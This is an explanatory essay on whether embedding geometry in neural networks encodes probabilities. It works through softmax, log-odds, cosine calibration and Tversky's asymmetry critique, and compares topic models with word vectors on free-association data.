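# Vector embeddings and probability: can the geometry of neural network representations be read as probabilistic relationships?

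## How a network turns vectors into probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so words, images and texts must be converted into numbers before it can process them. Each item is usually represented by a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called its embedding. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea, somewhat tentatively, to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on neural networks, and its use in language models to a 2000 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* gives embedding lengths of 4,096 numbers per word for Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 for GPT-3, two large language models from the first half of the 2020s.

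A list of numbers can also serve as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 4,096 fix a point in a space where distances and angles follow the same formulas as on the map. In such spaces, the embedding of "dog" tends to be closer to that of "cat" than to that of "chair", and many researchers read the whole arrangement as a map of meaning. A language model also uses these vectors to calculate probabilities, multiplying them together to get the chance that each possible word comes next. The distances and directions among the vectors might therefore represent similarities between things, probabilities, or both, and if they represent probabilities, it matters which ones. The last step of the calculation is short enough to work through by hand.

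### From a sentence to a hidden state

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. This is a conditional probability, p(y | x), the probability of y given x, where x is the text so far and y is the next piece. It equals p(x, y) / p(x), the probability of x and y together divided by the probability of x. Most large models work from left to right, producing one piece at a time, each conditioned on what came before (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

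Before a network processes a sentence such as Quanta Magazine's example, "I hired a pet sitter to feed my ____", software splits it into tokens, which are text fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A common way of making the vocabulary starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", then "th" and "e" become "the". Each token has a number that identifies one row of a table, and that row is the token's embedding. In the small model that *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* examines, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million numbers. At this stage the embedding of "feed" is the same in every sentence, because the network has not yet combined it with the embeddings of neighbouring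 tokens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information to each position in the text from the positions before it, through a mechanism called attention. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at each position, so a vector that goes in with 768 numbers comes out with 768. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. By the last layer, the hidden state at "my" depends on every token from "I" to "my", and the model computes its prediction for the next token from that one vector.

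Early and late hidden states have the same number of entries but may use them differently. The logit lens, a popular diagnostic technique, applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. This assumes that early layers already use the same arrangement as the last layer, an assumption that *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* calls faulty. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the best-known mathematical results about concepts and directions also cover only the final hidden state, because they start from the formula for the output probabilities. Everything derived below has the same limit.

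### Logits and softmax

The network has a second table at the output, also with one row per token. Each row is a token's unembedding vector. We write u(y) for the unembedding vector of token y and h for the last hidden state. In the demonstration model, the second table holds the same numbers as the first. This sharing is called weight tying, and it reduces the number of parameters. *LM head & weight tying* describes the same arrangement in a Qwen3.5 model with 24 layers. Other models train the two tables separately.

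The model scores each token by the dot product of h with the token's unembedding vector. To take a dot product, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results:

h · u = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

The score is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and their sum has no fixed value, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates every logit, which makes them all positive, and divides each by the total, which makes them add up to 1:

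p(y | x) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) defines a language model's next-token distribution in this form. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) find the same form in the attention mechanism and in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

Once the model has its probabilities, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training uses the same calculation. It runs the model over a lot of text and adjusts all the model's numbers, including both tables, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

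Suppose a toy model has two-entry vectors and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the pet-sitter sentence produces the last hidden state (2, 1). The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (0, −1) for "car". The logit of "dog" is then 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, and the same calculation gives 2 for "cat" and −1 for "car". The exponentials of these logits are about 9.03, 7.39 and 0.37, which sum to about 16.78, so "dog" has probability 9.03 / 16.78, or about 0.54. The last columns of the table give the results for a hidden state twice as long.

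| Token | Unembedding vector | Cosine with h | Logit, h = (2, 1) | Probability | Logit, h = (4, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 2 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.40 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 | 2.2 | 0.54 | 4.4 | 0.60 |
| car | (0, −1) | −0.45 | −1 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.001 |

### What angles and distances leave out

The cosine in the table is the usual measure of similarity between vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between them, and to compute it one divides the dot product by both lengths:

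cos(h, u) = h · u / (‖h‖ ‖u‖)

where the length ‖h‖ is the square root of h · h. The cosine runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. Euclidean distance is the other familiar measure, the straight-line distance between two points, ‖h − u‖ = √((h₁ − u₁)² + (h₂ − u₂)² + …). *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), which compares texts by their embeddings, prefers the cosine on the ground that Euclidean distance becomes unreliable when a space has very many dimensions.

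In the toy model, the cosines rank the three tokens in the same order as the probabilities because all three unembedding vectors have length 1. But the cosines do not determine the probabilities. Doubling the hidden state leaves every cosine unchanged but lowers the probability of "car" from about 1 in 46 to about 1 in 1,000. Lengthening the hidden state without changing its direction makes the distribution more lopsided. Dividing all logits by one half has the same effect as doubling the hidden state, and engineers do this with a setting called temperature when they want less varied output. Euclidean distance is an even worse guide to probability here. Doubling the hidden state from (2, 1) to (4, 2) increases its distance from the vector for "dog" from 1.26 to 3.49, yet the probability of "dog" goes up.

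Unembedding vectors can differ in length, so the token with the highest cosine to the hidden state is not always the most probable. If the vector for "cat" were (2, 0), its angle to the hidden state (2, 1) would be the same as before, and "dog" would still have the higher cosine. But the logit of "cat" would be 4 and its probability about 0.85.

In a real model, doubling the last hidden state may not be possible. Qwen3.5, for example, normalises the vector to a standard scale just before scoring. Scale still affects the probabilities, but through the model's fixed weights. If all the unembedding vectors in the toy model are doubled and the hidden state is left alone, the cosines again stay the same, while the probabilities become 0.40, 0.60 and 0.001.

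### The log-odds of two tokens

There is one place where a direction among the vectors has an exact meaning in terms of probability. The odds of one token against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With the hidden state (2, 1), the odds of "dog" against "cat" are 0.54 / 0.44, or about 1.22, and the log-odds are 0.2. The two logits, 2.2 and 2, also differ by 0.2, and this always happens. Any two tokens a and b share the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities:

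log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = h · u(a) − h · u(b) = h · (u(a) − u(b))

The log-odds are therefore a linear function of the hidden state, whose weights are the entries of u(a) − u(b), the difference of the two unembedding vectors. For "dog" against "cat", that difference is (−0.2, 0.6), and its dot product with the hidden state (2, 1) is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. Moving the hidden state a given distance raises these log-odds the most when the move is in the direction of (−0.2, 0.6), and a move at right angles to that direction doesn't change them. The two tokens are equally probable at any hidden state whose first entry is three times its second, such as (3, 1).

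A token's logit alone does not determine its probability. The log-probability of "cat" is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which depends on every token in the vocabulary. When the hidden state doubled, the probability of "cat" fell even though its logit rose from 2 to 4.

The formula also bears on the well-known finding that the step from the word vector for "king" to that for "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman". If these two differences are parallel in the unembedding vectors, then a lemma in *All or None* (2024) shows that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to those of "woman" against "man", with the same ratio in every context. Conversely, proportional log-odds imply that the differences are parallel, but only along directions in which the model's hidden states vary. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language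 Models* (2024) makes a related argument from training. If a model has learned log-odds for a concept such as gender that depend only on that concept and not on the rest of the context, then the differences for all word pairs that vary only in gender must be parallel, except for a component that the argument does not constrain.

The derivation is sound, but its premise is strong. Chess commentary shifts the odds between "king" and "queen", but there is no reason to expect a matching shift between "man" and "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations* acknowledges that the assumption of matching log-odds may be restrictive, so for real vocabularies the vector differences should be roughly parallel at best.

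A concept can also have a direction among the hidden states, which is easy to confuse with its direction among the unembedding vectors because both are lists with the same number of entries. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, distinguishes the two. The unembedding vector for "woman" minus the one for "man" concerns a change in the model's output, while the hidden state for "She is the monarch of England" minus the one for "He is the monarch of England" results from a change in its input.

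Two techniques, probing and steering, rely on directions of either sort. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's vectors. It usually computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, which another function turns into a probability. Steering changes a network's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs, typically by adding a multiple of some direction. In the toy model, adding (−0.2, 0.6) to the hidden state (2, 1) steers from "cat" towards "dog", raising the probability of "dog" from 0.54 to 0.64. It also lowers the probability of "car" from 0.022 to 0.012, an unintended side effect of the kind Park and colleagues warn of in full-sized models.

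Log-odds compare two tokens within one distribution. To compare two whole distributions P and Q, one can use the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which averages the log-ratio of the two over the outcomes, weighted by P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Unlike a distance, which is the same from "dog" to "cat" as from "cat" to "dog", it depends on the order. Let P be the toy model's distribution at (2, 1) and Q the one at (4, 2). Then KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.052 and KL(Q ‖ P) about 0.023. The first is larger because P gives "car" a small but appreciable probability, while Q gives it almost none. Order also matters for conditional probabilities, since p(y | x) generally differs from p(x | y), and for human word associations.

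### Two readings of the vectors

On the geometric reading, positions and directions carry the meaning. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* traces this idea to work older than neural language models. In 1980, Roger Shepard used a statistical method to place mental representations as points so that the distances between them matched people's judgements of similarity, and in 2000 Peter Gärdenfors described concepts as regions in a space of qualities. Word vectors renewed interest in the idea. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported the regularity about "king" and "queen" in 2013, and the broader claim that networks represent concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. *What's in an embedding?* (2024) goes much further and argues, against critics who see only autocomplete,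 that language models have an empirical, "geometry"-like understanding. It adds that this understanding is unreliable because it comes from incomplete and noisy data.

The evidence for tidy directions is less consistent than the famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues cite results for GloVe, a widely used method for making word vectors. Its vectors scored 75% on some analogy tests ("a is to b as c is to what?") but under 30% on a larger benchmark from 2016.

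The probabilistic reading treats the vectors as coordinates for probability distributions. Two hidden states are close if they produce similar distributions, regardless of the Euclidean distance between them. Park and colleagues argue for this reading in the case of softmax models. Methods for finding and steering concepts often assume that the space of hidden states is flat, with Euclidean distances that mean the same everywhere, but Park and colleagues see little reason to expect that. They propose using information geometry instead, which studies spaces whose points are probability distributions and whose distances come from the differences between them. In the toy model, the hidden states (4, 2) and (3, −1) are both 2.24 away from (2, 1). Moving from (2, 1) to (4, 2) keeps "dog" most likely and gives a KL divergence of 0.05 from the original distribution. Moving to (3, −1) instead makes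 "cat" most likely, with a probability of 0.70, and the divergence is 0.27, about five times as large.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can transform hidden states and unembedding vectors together without changing any output probability, which is another reason to distrust distances between these vectors.

In 2025 the dispute spread beyond machine learning and ran for weeks on the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list for the digital humanities. In *repetition vs intelligence*, the Shakespeare scholar Gabriel Egan (2025) wrote that "king" and "queen" lie near each other because people say similar things about kings and queens, with the gender flipped. He added that the step from "king" to "queen" encodes gender, since the same step from "trousers" ends near "skirt". Egan was answering Tim Smithers, who held that no semantics of any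 kind enters the computation, that closeness between vectors is an artefact of the statistics of token patterns, and that talk of meaning is a story people add. Smithers was objecting to any semantic reading of the vectors, not defending information geometry.

That objection proves less than it seems. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from distributional semantics, a theory dating back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954 that defines a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs. If the theory is correct and models capture the relations it describes, relations of meaning should appear as geometric relations between vectors. On this view, the geometry comes from the statistics, so pointing to the statistics does not discredit the geometry. Someone who thinks meaning also requires reference to things in the world will be less convinced, and measuring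 vectors is unlikely to settle that part of the disagreement.

Both men also made testable claims. Egan wrote that the dimensions of the space themselves encode meaning. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* takes the more usual position that single dimensions are not interpretable and only all of them together encode relations of meaning. In a June 2025 reply, Egan himself gave a good reason not to expect a separate meaning for each axis. When his students score animals for fluffiness and cuteness and plot the results, the scores rise together even though the axes are at right angles. In a July 2025 letter, Smithers demanded tests of vector arithmetic on a broad range of examples, which is fair. But he was wrong to add that nobody looks for the failures, given the 2016 benchmark on which GloVe did so badly. He also asked what a vector's length is for if its direction carries the meaning.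 For the last hidden state of a softmax model, the length multiplies all the log-odds, so it sets how strongly the prediction favors some outcomes over others.

### Four probabilities

People who call vectors "probabilistic" may mean that the vectors encode any one of at least four different probabilities.

One probabilistic relationship between words is co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in a body of text. Researchers can measure it by counting, without a network, and they usually compare the count with what chance would give, as pointwise mutual information (PMI) does. The count ignores word order if the window around each word extends equally in both directions. It also combines all the contexts in which a word appears.

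Unlike a co-occurrence count, the softmax's next-token probability, p(y | x), depends on word order and on the whole text so far. "York" is very likely after "New", but "New" is unlikely after "York", even though the pair has the same co-occurrence count in either order. Words that are likely to appear next to each other also need not have similar vectors. "Dog" and "cat" are similar because they can fill the same gap in a sentence, which neighbouring words seldom can.

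A vector might also encode probabilities about the hidden causes of a text, such as the writer's language or the rule behind a series of numbers. A probability distribution over these causes, given the text so far, is called a belief state. Two belief states can differ even when they give the same next-token probabilities. For example, a series that begins 1, 2 may be plain counting or part of the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Both continue with 3, and they first differ at the number after that, which is 4 for counting and 5 for Fibonacci. The next-token probabilities after "1, 2" are therefore the same whether counting is nearly certain or only as likely as Fibonacci.

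The density of inputs, p(x), describes how common an input is. It matters most for images, where a network may have no next token to predict. The joint probability p(x, y) is p(x) times p(y | x), and the softmax supplies only p(y | x), so an image classifier can put 99% on "dog" for a picture unlike anything in its training data. A language model does give the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the next-token probabilities at each step. Calculating it requires the probabilities from every step, and the last hidden state directly supplies only those for the next token.

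A result about one of these probabilities cannot be applied to another without a separate argument. Much of Smithers's July letter, for example, attacks the claim that GloVe captures meaning. GloVe fits its word vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. Models such as GPT-3 learn their token vectors, along with all their other weights, by training on next-token prediction, but Smithers says they get them the way GloVe does. His doubts about co-occurrence tables may be justified for GloVe, but the letter gives no separate argument for applying them to GPT-3.

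## Why a similarity score is not a probability

Programs that search, remove duplicate texts or reuse stored answers often accept a pair of embeddings as a match if their cosine reaches a threshold such as 0.8. Most of these cosines fall between 0 and 1, so 0.8 can be misread as an 80% chance, even though it is unclear what event that chance would refer to.

### What a number needs in order to be a probability

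A probability is assigned to an event, something that either happens or doesn't, such as the next token being "dog" or two questions having the same answer. The probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1. Probabilities used as forecasts should also be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time.

A cosine similarity does not specify an event to which a probability could apply. Whether two texts are similar depends on the respect in which they are compared. *Respects for Similarity* cites a 1985 argument by the psychologists Murphy and Medin that how similar two objects are has no unique answer, because the weight of each feature changes with the context and the task. For example, "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank cut its rates" are similar when sorting articles by subject but opposite when answering questions about interest rates.

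Cosines also don't add up to 1. In the toy model, the cosines of the hidden state (2, 1) with "cat", "dog" and "car" were 0.89, 0.98 and −0.45, which sum to 1.42. A softmax converts them into values that do add up to 1, about 0.42, 0.46 and 0.11. But multiplying the cosines by 10 before the softmax gives 0.29, 0.71 and almost 0, and the cosines alone give no reason to prefer either result. To get the model's actual probabilities (0.44, 0.54 and 0.02), we have to multiply the cosines by about 2.24, the length of the hidden state, which the cosine leaves out.

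*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares cosines from six encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector, with human ratings of similarity. The ratings come from the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people scored from 0 to 5. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. People rated 24.5% of the 1,379 test pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the share of pairs with a cosine that high was 17.5% for the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% for gte-base.

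The encoders were much better at ranking pairs. Their rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were between 0.81 and 0.86. So comparing cosines from the same encoder is informative, but a cosine's absolute value depends on how that encoder spreads out its vectors.

### Making a score into a probability

The remedy is to fit a curve. One takes pairs with known labels, computes the cosine of each, and looks for an increasing function g that turns cosines into labels as accurately as possible. A common choice is the sigmoid:

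g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

Here s is the cosine, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and a and b together set where it crosses one half. Tacheny fitted this curve and two more flexible ones to 5,749 rated pairs, separately for each encoder. On the test pairs, calibration reduced the average gap between score and rating from as much as 0.359 to between 0.013 and 0.039. When pairs were accepted at a raw cosine threshold of 0.8, only 29% to 73% of the accepted pairs had human ratings of 0.8 or higher, depending on the encoder. With calibrated scores, this rose to between 79% and 86%.

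These calibrated scores are not probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 predicts an average rating of 4 out of 5, and Tacheny warns that it is not the chance that a stored answer is correct. To estimate that chance, the curve must be fitted to labels that are 1 for a pair of questions with the same answer and 0 for a pair with different answers. The average label among pairs with a given cosine is then the fraction of those pairs with the same answer, so the curve estimates p(same answer | cosine = s). One minus that value estimates the probability that the answers differ. If a program scores ten stored answers this way, the ten probabilities need not add up to 1, because several of the answers may be correct, or none.

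The curve also depends on how common the event is in the data. Suppose 30% of duplicate pairs and 3% of other pairs have a cosine near 0.8. In a test set where half the pairs are duplicates, a cosine near 0.8 means a 91% chance of a duplicate (0.15 / 0.165). In a collection where one pair in a hundred is a duplicate, the same cosine from the same encoder means a chance of about 9% (0.003 / 0.0327).

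Tacheny tested the rating curves on two other datasets without refitting them, and the calibrated values no longer matched the human ratings. For three of the six encoders, they were further from the ratings than the raw cosines were. On SICK-R, one of the two datasets, the average gap between all-mpnet-base-v2's scores and the human ratings was 0.041 before calibration and about 0.11 after. The annotators of both datasets had rated how related the sentences were, and sentences can be related without being similar. Tacheny thinks the different instructions are the most likely cause but cannot separate their effect from that of the different sentences.

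Calibration also cannot remove the symmetry of cosine similarity. The cosine of a with b equals the cosine of b with a, so any function of the cosine gives the same result in both directions. This is fine for predicting whether two questions are duplicates, because their order doesn't matter. It fails for events whose probability can depend on direction, such as a person thinking of b on hearing a, which psychologists were debating decades before anyone calibrated a sentence encoder.

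### Tversky's case against distance

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned the practice of representing things as points and their dissimilarity as the distance between points. Any distance d must satisfy three axioms:

- Minimality: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0, so nothing is closer to a than a itself.
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

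Tversky's best evidence was against the assumption that similarity is symmetric. He chose 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent member, and asked 69 students which way round they would state the similarity. 66 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of every pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. In an experiment with briefly flashed letters, participants mistook a letter for one that contained all its strokes (F for E, for example) 17.1% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time.

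To explain this, Tversky replaced points with sets of features. Similarity rises with the features that two things share and falls with those that only one of them has:

S(a, b) = θ f(shared) − α f(only a) − β f(only b)

The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. In "a is like b", people focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose the features North Korea and China share have a salience of 8, the features only North Korea has have a salience of 2, and the features only China has have a salience of 22. With θ = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 8 − 0.6 − 2.2 = 5.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is only 8 − 6.6 − 0.2 = 1.2, because the features only China has get the larger weight.

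Tversky was more cautious about the triangle inequality. In his example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He conceded that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality, since ratings don't show how many units of distance lie between two countries. He also thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts.

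His argument does not show that similarity is a probability, and the feature model contains no probabilities. A conditional probability can differ by direction, as with "New" and "York", but the joint probability p(a, b) is symmetric by definition. Because cosine is symmetric, it cannot be read as p(b | a), but symmetry alone does not rule out reading it as p(a, b).

### Points against topics

Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007), tested a spatial and a probabilistic model of word meaning against each other. Both models used the same table, which records how often each of 26,243 words occurs in each of 37,651 educational texts. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the spatial model, compresses each word's row in the table into a vector of at most 700 numbers and compares words by cosine. The probabilistic model assumes that each text mixes several topics,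 where a topic is a probability distribution over words. It measures how strongly word a suggests word b by averaging over the topics z that a might belong to:

p(b | a) = Σ p(b | z) p(z | a)

The researchers compared both models with free-association data, for which people see a cue word and give the first word that comes to mind. The fraction of people who answer "keg" with "beer" estimates the conditional probability of a clearly defined event, that a person shown "keg" answers "beer". The topic model did better overall. Its median rank for the most common human answer was 18 among 4,470 candidates, compared with 31 for LSA, and it ranked that answer first for 16% of the cues, compared with 12% for LSA.

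Their example for the triangle inequality was "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle". People strongly associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but hardly ever "asteroid" with "buckle". Topics can easily reproduce this pattern. Suppose there are two equally common topics, space and clothing. The space topic gives "asteroid" and "belt" a probability of 0.1 each and "buckle" 0. The clothing topic gives "belt" and "buckle" 0.1 each and "asteroid" 0. "Asteroid" can only come from the space topic, so p(belt | asteroid) is 0.1 and p(buckle | asteroid) is 0. "Belt" is equally likely to come from either topic, so p(buckle | belt) is 0.05.

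A cosine is more constrained than a probability, because angles obey the triangle inequality. If a has a cosine of 0.8 with b, and b has a cosine of 0.8 with c, then the cosine of a with c must be at least 0.28. In LSA, "belt" had the 13th highest cosine with "asteroid", and "buckle" had the 2nd highest with "belt". "Buckle" ranked 41st for "asteroid", ahead of "tail", "impact" and "shower". But the constraint is weak at lower values, since two cosines of 0.7 allow the third to be slightly negative. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that false associations like this one are hard to find, because LSA usually places the words that could produce them far enough apart that the limit has no effect.

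Asymmetry is much more common. Of 45,063 word pairs in which at least one word had prompted the other, 86% had an association at least ten times stronger in one direction, including pairs for which nobody gave the reverse answer. People given "keg" often answer "beer", for example, but seldom the reverse. A cosine cannot represent these differences because it is the same in both directions. The topic model predicted the right direction for 79.8% of the asymmetric pairs.

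That sounds like a clear win for topics, but simply guessing that the more frequent word is the likelier response is right for 79.4%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Bayes' rule explains why the two are so close. When both conditional probabilities come from the same joint distribution, as they do in this topic model,

p(b | a) / p(a | b) = p(b) / p(a)

All the asymmetry therefore comes from how common the two words are. In the two-topic example, p(belt | buckle) is 0.1 and p(buckle | belt) is 0.05 because "belt" is twice as common as "buckle". Human associations need not follow this rule, since people's answers to "keg" and "beer" come from separate trials and may not fit any single joint distribution. The topic model's success shows that a probabilistic representation permits asymmetry, but it is weaker evidence that topics explain why people's associations are asymmetric.

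### The test on word2vec and GloVe

Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the comparison with GloVe and word2vec, another widely used method for making word vectors. Their human data were the Nelson norms, the same association data that Griffiths and colleagues had used, with about 6,000 participants and 5,018 cues. They measured the association between two words both by cosine and by a conditional probability, which they obtained by applying a softmax to the dot products of the word vectors:

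p(b | a) = exp(b · a) / Σ exp(w · a)

where the sum runs over all words w. Only the conditional probability has a chance of matching human asymmetry.

Using conditional probability instead of cosine made little difference to how well the word vectors predicted the overall strength of association. Their rank correlations with the human data ranged from 0.16 to 0.27, and switching measures changed them by at most 0.03. The topic model had no advantage, with a correlation of 0.20, and raw co-occurrence counts did about as well, at 0.20 and 0.21.

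In the test of the triangle inequality, when people strongly associated a with b and b with c, the association from a to c was still often close to zero. The topic model and the co-occurrence counts reproduced this pattern, but the word vectors did not, even when the researchers used conditional probabilities. In the word vectors, two strong links never came with a very weak third one.

The asymmetry test used the 7,096 cue–response pairs for which the norms also contain the reverse association. It measured the rank correlation, across these pairs, between the ratio p(b | a) / p(a | b) in the human data and the same ratio from each model. Of word2vec's two variants, CBOW predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word.

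| Training text | word2vec, CBOW | word2vec, skip-gram | GloVe | Topic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational texts, 8 million words | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia, 3.9 billion words | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.43 | not tested |
| Largest ready-made vectors | 0.20 | not tested | 0.48 | not tested |

The paper concludes that both kinds of word vector cannot predict features of human judgement such as asymmetry. Word2vec's scores are indeed poor, but GloVe's best score is practically the same as the topic model's, so the conclusion is too strong for GloVe. The topic model's advantage is that it needed less text, since GloVe needed about 6 billion words to reach that score. Even this advantage is uncertain, because an implementation error limited the researchers to GloVe's default settings on the two smaller collections.

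The formula itself puts word2vec at a disadvantage. Word2vec has two vectors for each word, an input vector v for when the word serves as the cue and an output vector v′ for when the model predicts it. Nematzadeh and colleagues give word2vec's own probability correctly, with exp(v′(b) · v(a)) in the numerator. The conditional probability they then tested, as written, has just one vector per word. This matters a great deal for asymmetry. With one vector, the numerator of p(b | a) is the same as that of p(a | b), and it cancels:

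p(b | a) / p(a | b) = Z(b) / Z(a)

where Z(a) is the softmax denominator for cue a. The toy vectors for "cat" and "car" show the effect. Their dot product is 0, so the numerator is 1 in both directions. The denominator is 5.94 for the cue "cat" and 4.27 for "car", which makes p(car | cat) 0.17 and p(cat | car) 0.23. The whole difference comes from one number per word, which reflects how large that word's dot products with the entire vocabulary are. In word2vec's own formula, v′(b) · v(a) and v′(a) · v(b) can differ, so a specific pair of words can have an asymmetry of its own.

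Dot products between two input vectors have another problem. Methods with separate word and context vectors fit the products of word vectors with context vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) points out, for one such method, that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the word vectors and compensate for it in the context vectors. Products between two word vectors, or between two context vectors, are therefore partly arbitrary.

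The low scores for word2vec are therefore not a fair test of the probabilities it learned. This objection is weaker for GloVe, because when the co-occurrence counts are symmetric, its two tables differ only because of their random starting values. But GloVe also fits a separate bias number for each word, which the tested formula leaves out.

*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) found that human judgements of how closely one word pair's relation resembles another's also violate symmetry and the triangle inequality, and that word2vec and GloVe cannot account for this.

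### Replies from the spatial side

Some of the objections to cosines don't apply to dot products, because a dot product is not a distance. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 0), so a word can score higher with another word than with itself. Dot products also don't obey the triangle inequality. When Griffiths and colleagues used them instead of cosines in LSA, strong links from word A to B and from B to C no longer forced a strong link from A to C. The median rank of the most common human answer improved from 31 to 28, compared with 18 for the topic model.

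*Prediction and Semantic Association*, an earlier paper by Griffiths and Steyvers, explains that the dot product of two LSA word vectors is roughly proportional to the joint probability of finding both words in the same text, provided the texts don't vary too much in length. The approximation is loose because LSA reweights the counts to reduce the effect of word frequency. It still gives the dot product a probabilistic meaning that the cosine lacks, and it explains why the dot product is symmetric.

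The scores in a language model's softmax are not symmetric. The score of "York" after "New" is the dot product of a hidden state and an unembedding vector, and the score of "New" after "York" uses a different hidden state and a different unembedding vector.

Other defenders of spatial models kept the symmetric distances and attributed the asymmetry to how people respond. Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, argue that free association depends on both memory and a process that selects an answer from it. They modeled that process with a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, which divides the similarity of cue and answer by the summed similarities of the cue's strongest competitors. People who hear "stork" often answer "baby", but the reverse is rare. In BEAGLE, one of three spatial models in the study, "baby" was the 22nd most similar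 word to "stork", while "stork" was 9,279th for "baby". The similarity between the two words is the same in both directions, but "stork" has far more competitors as an answer to "baby".

With this rule, BEAGLE and a simple co-occurrence measure predicted the direction of human asymmetries about as well as the topic model did, but LSA remained near chance. Jones and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is fair, especially as they picked the number of competitors that worked best for each model. Like the one-vector softmax, Luce's rule turns symmetric similarities into probabilities by dividing by a total that depends on the cue. The defence succeeds by adding this calculation to the space, since the distances alone still don't give the probability of an answer.

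Jones and colleagues also dispute the evidence on the triangle inequality. An answer that nobody gave to a cue counts as zero association, but it may still have some similarity to the cue. When they kept only the 80,212 word triples in which people had made all three associations, stronger first and second links tended to come with a stronger third link (correlation 0.42). This weakens the case that free associations break the inequality. But leaving out the zeros also removes triples such as asteroid–belt–buckle, which prompted the objection.

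A more radical solution is to give each word several positions. In *Modeling Semantic Similarities in Multiple Maps*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2009) fitted 40 two-dimensional maps to association data for 5,019 words. Each word has a point and a weight in every map, and its weights add up to 1. Two words are strongly associated if they are close together in at least one map where both have a high weight. "Tie" can be next to "tuxedo" in one map and next to "knot" in another, while "tuxedo" and "knot" stay far apart.

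The maps can also produce asymmetry. In the paper's illustration, North Korea has its whole weight in one map, near China, while China has a quarter of its weight there and the rest in a second map among other countries. China's association is therefore split among more countries than North Korea's. Real associations can be very lopsided. In the data behind the maps, the probability of answering "scissors" with "cut" was 0.879, against 0.034 for the reverse. According to van der Maaten and Hinton, multiple maps also predict word associations better than traditional semantic spaces. The output is a conditional probability that still depends heavily on distances, but each distance counts only within its own map.

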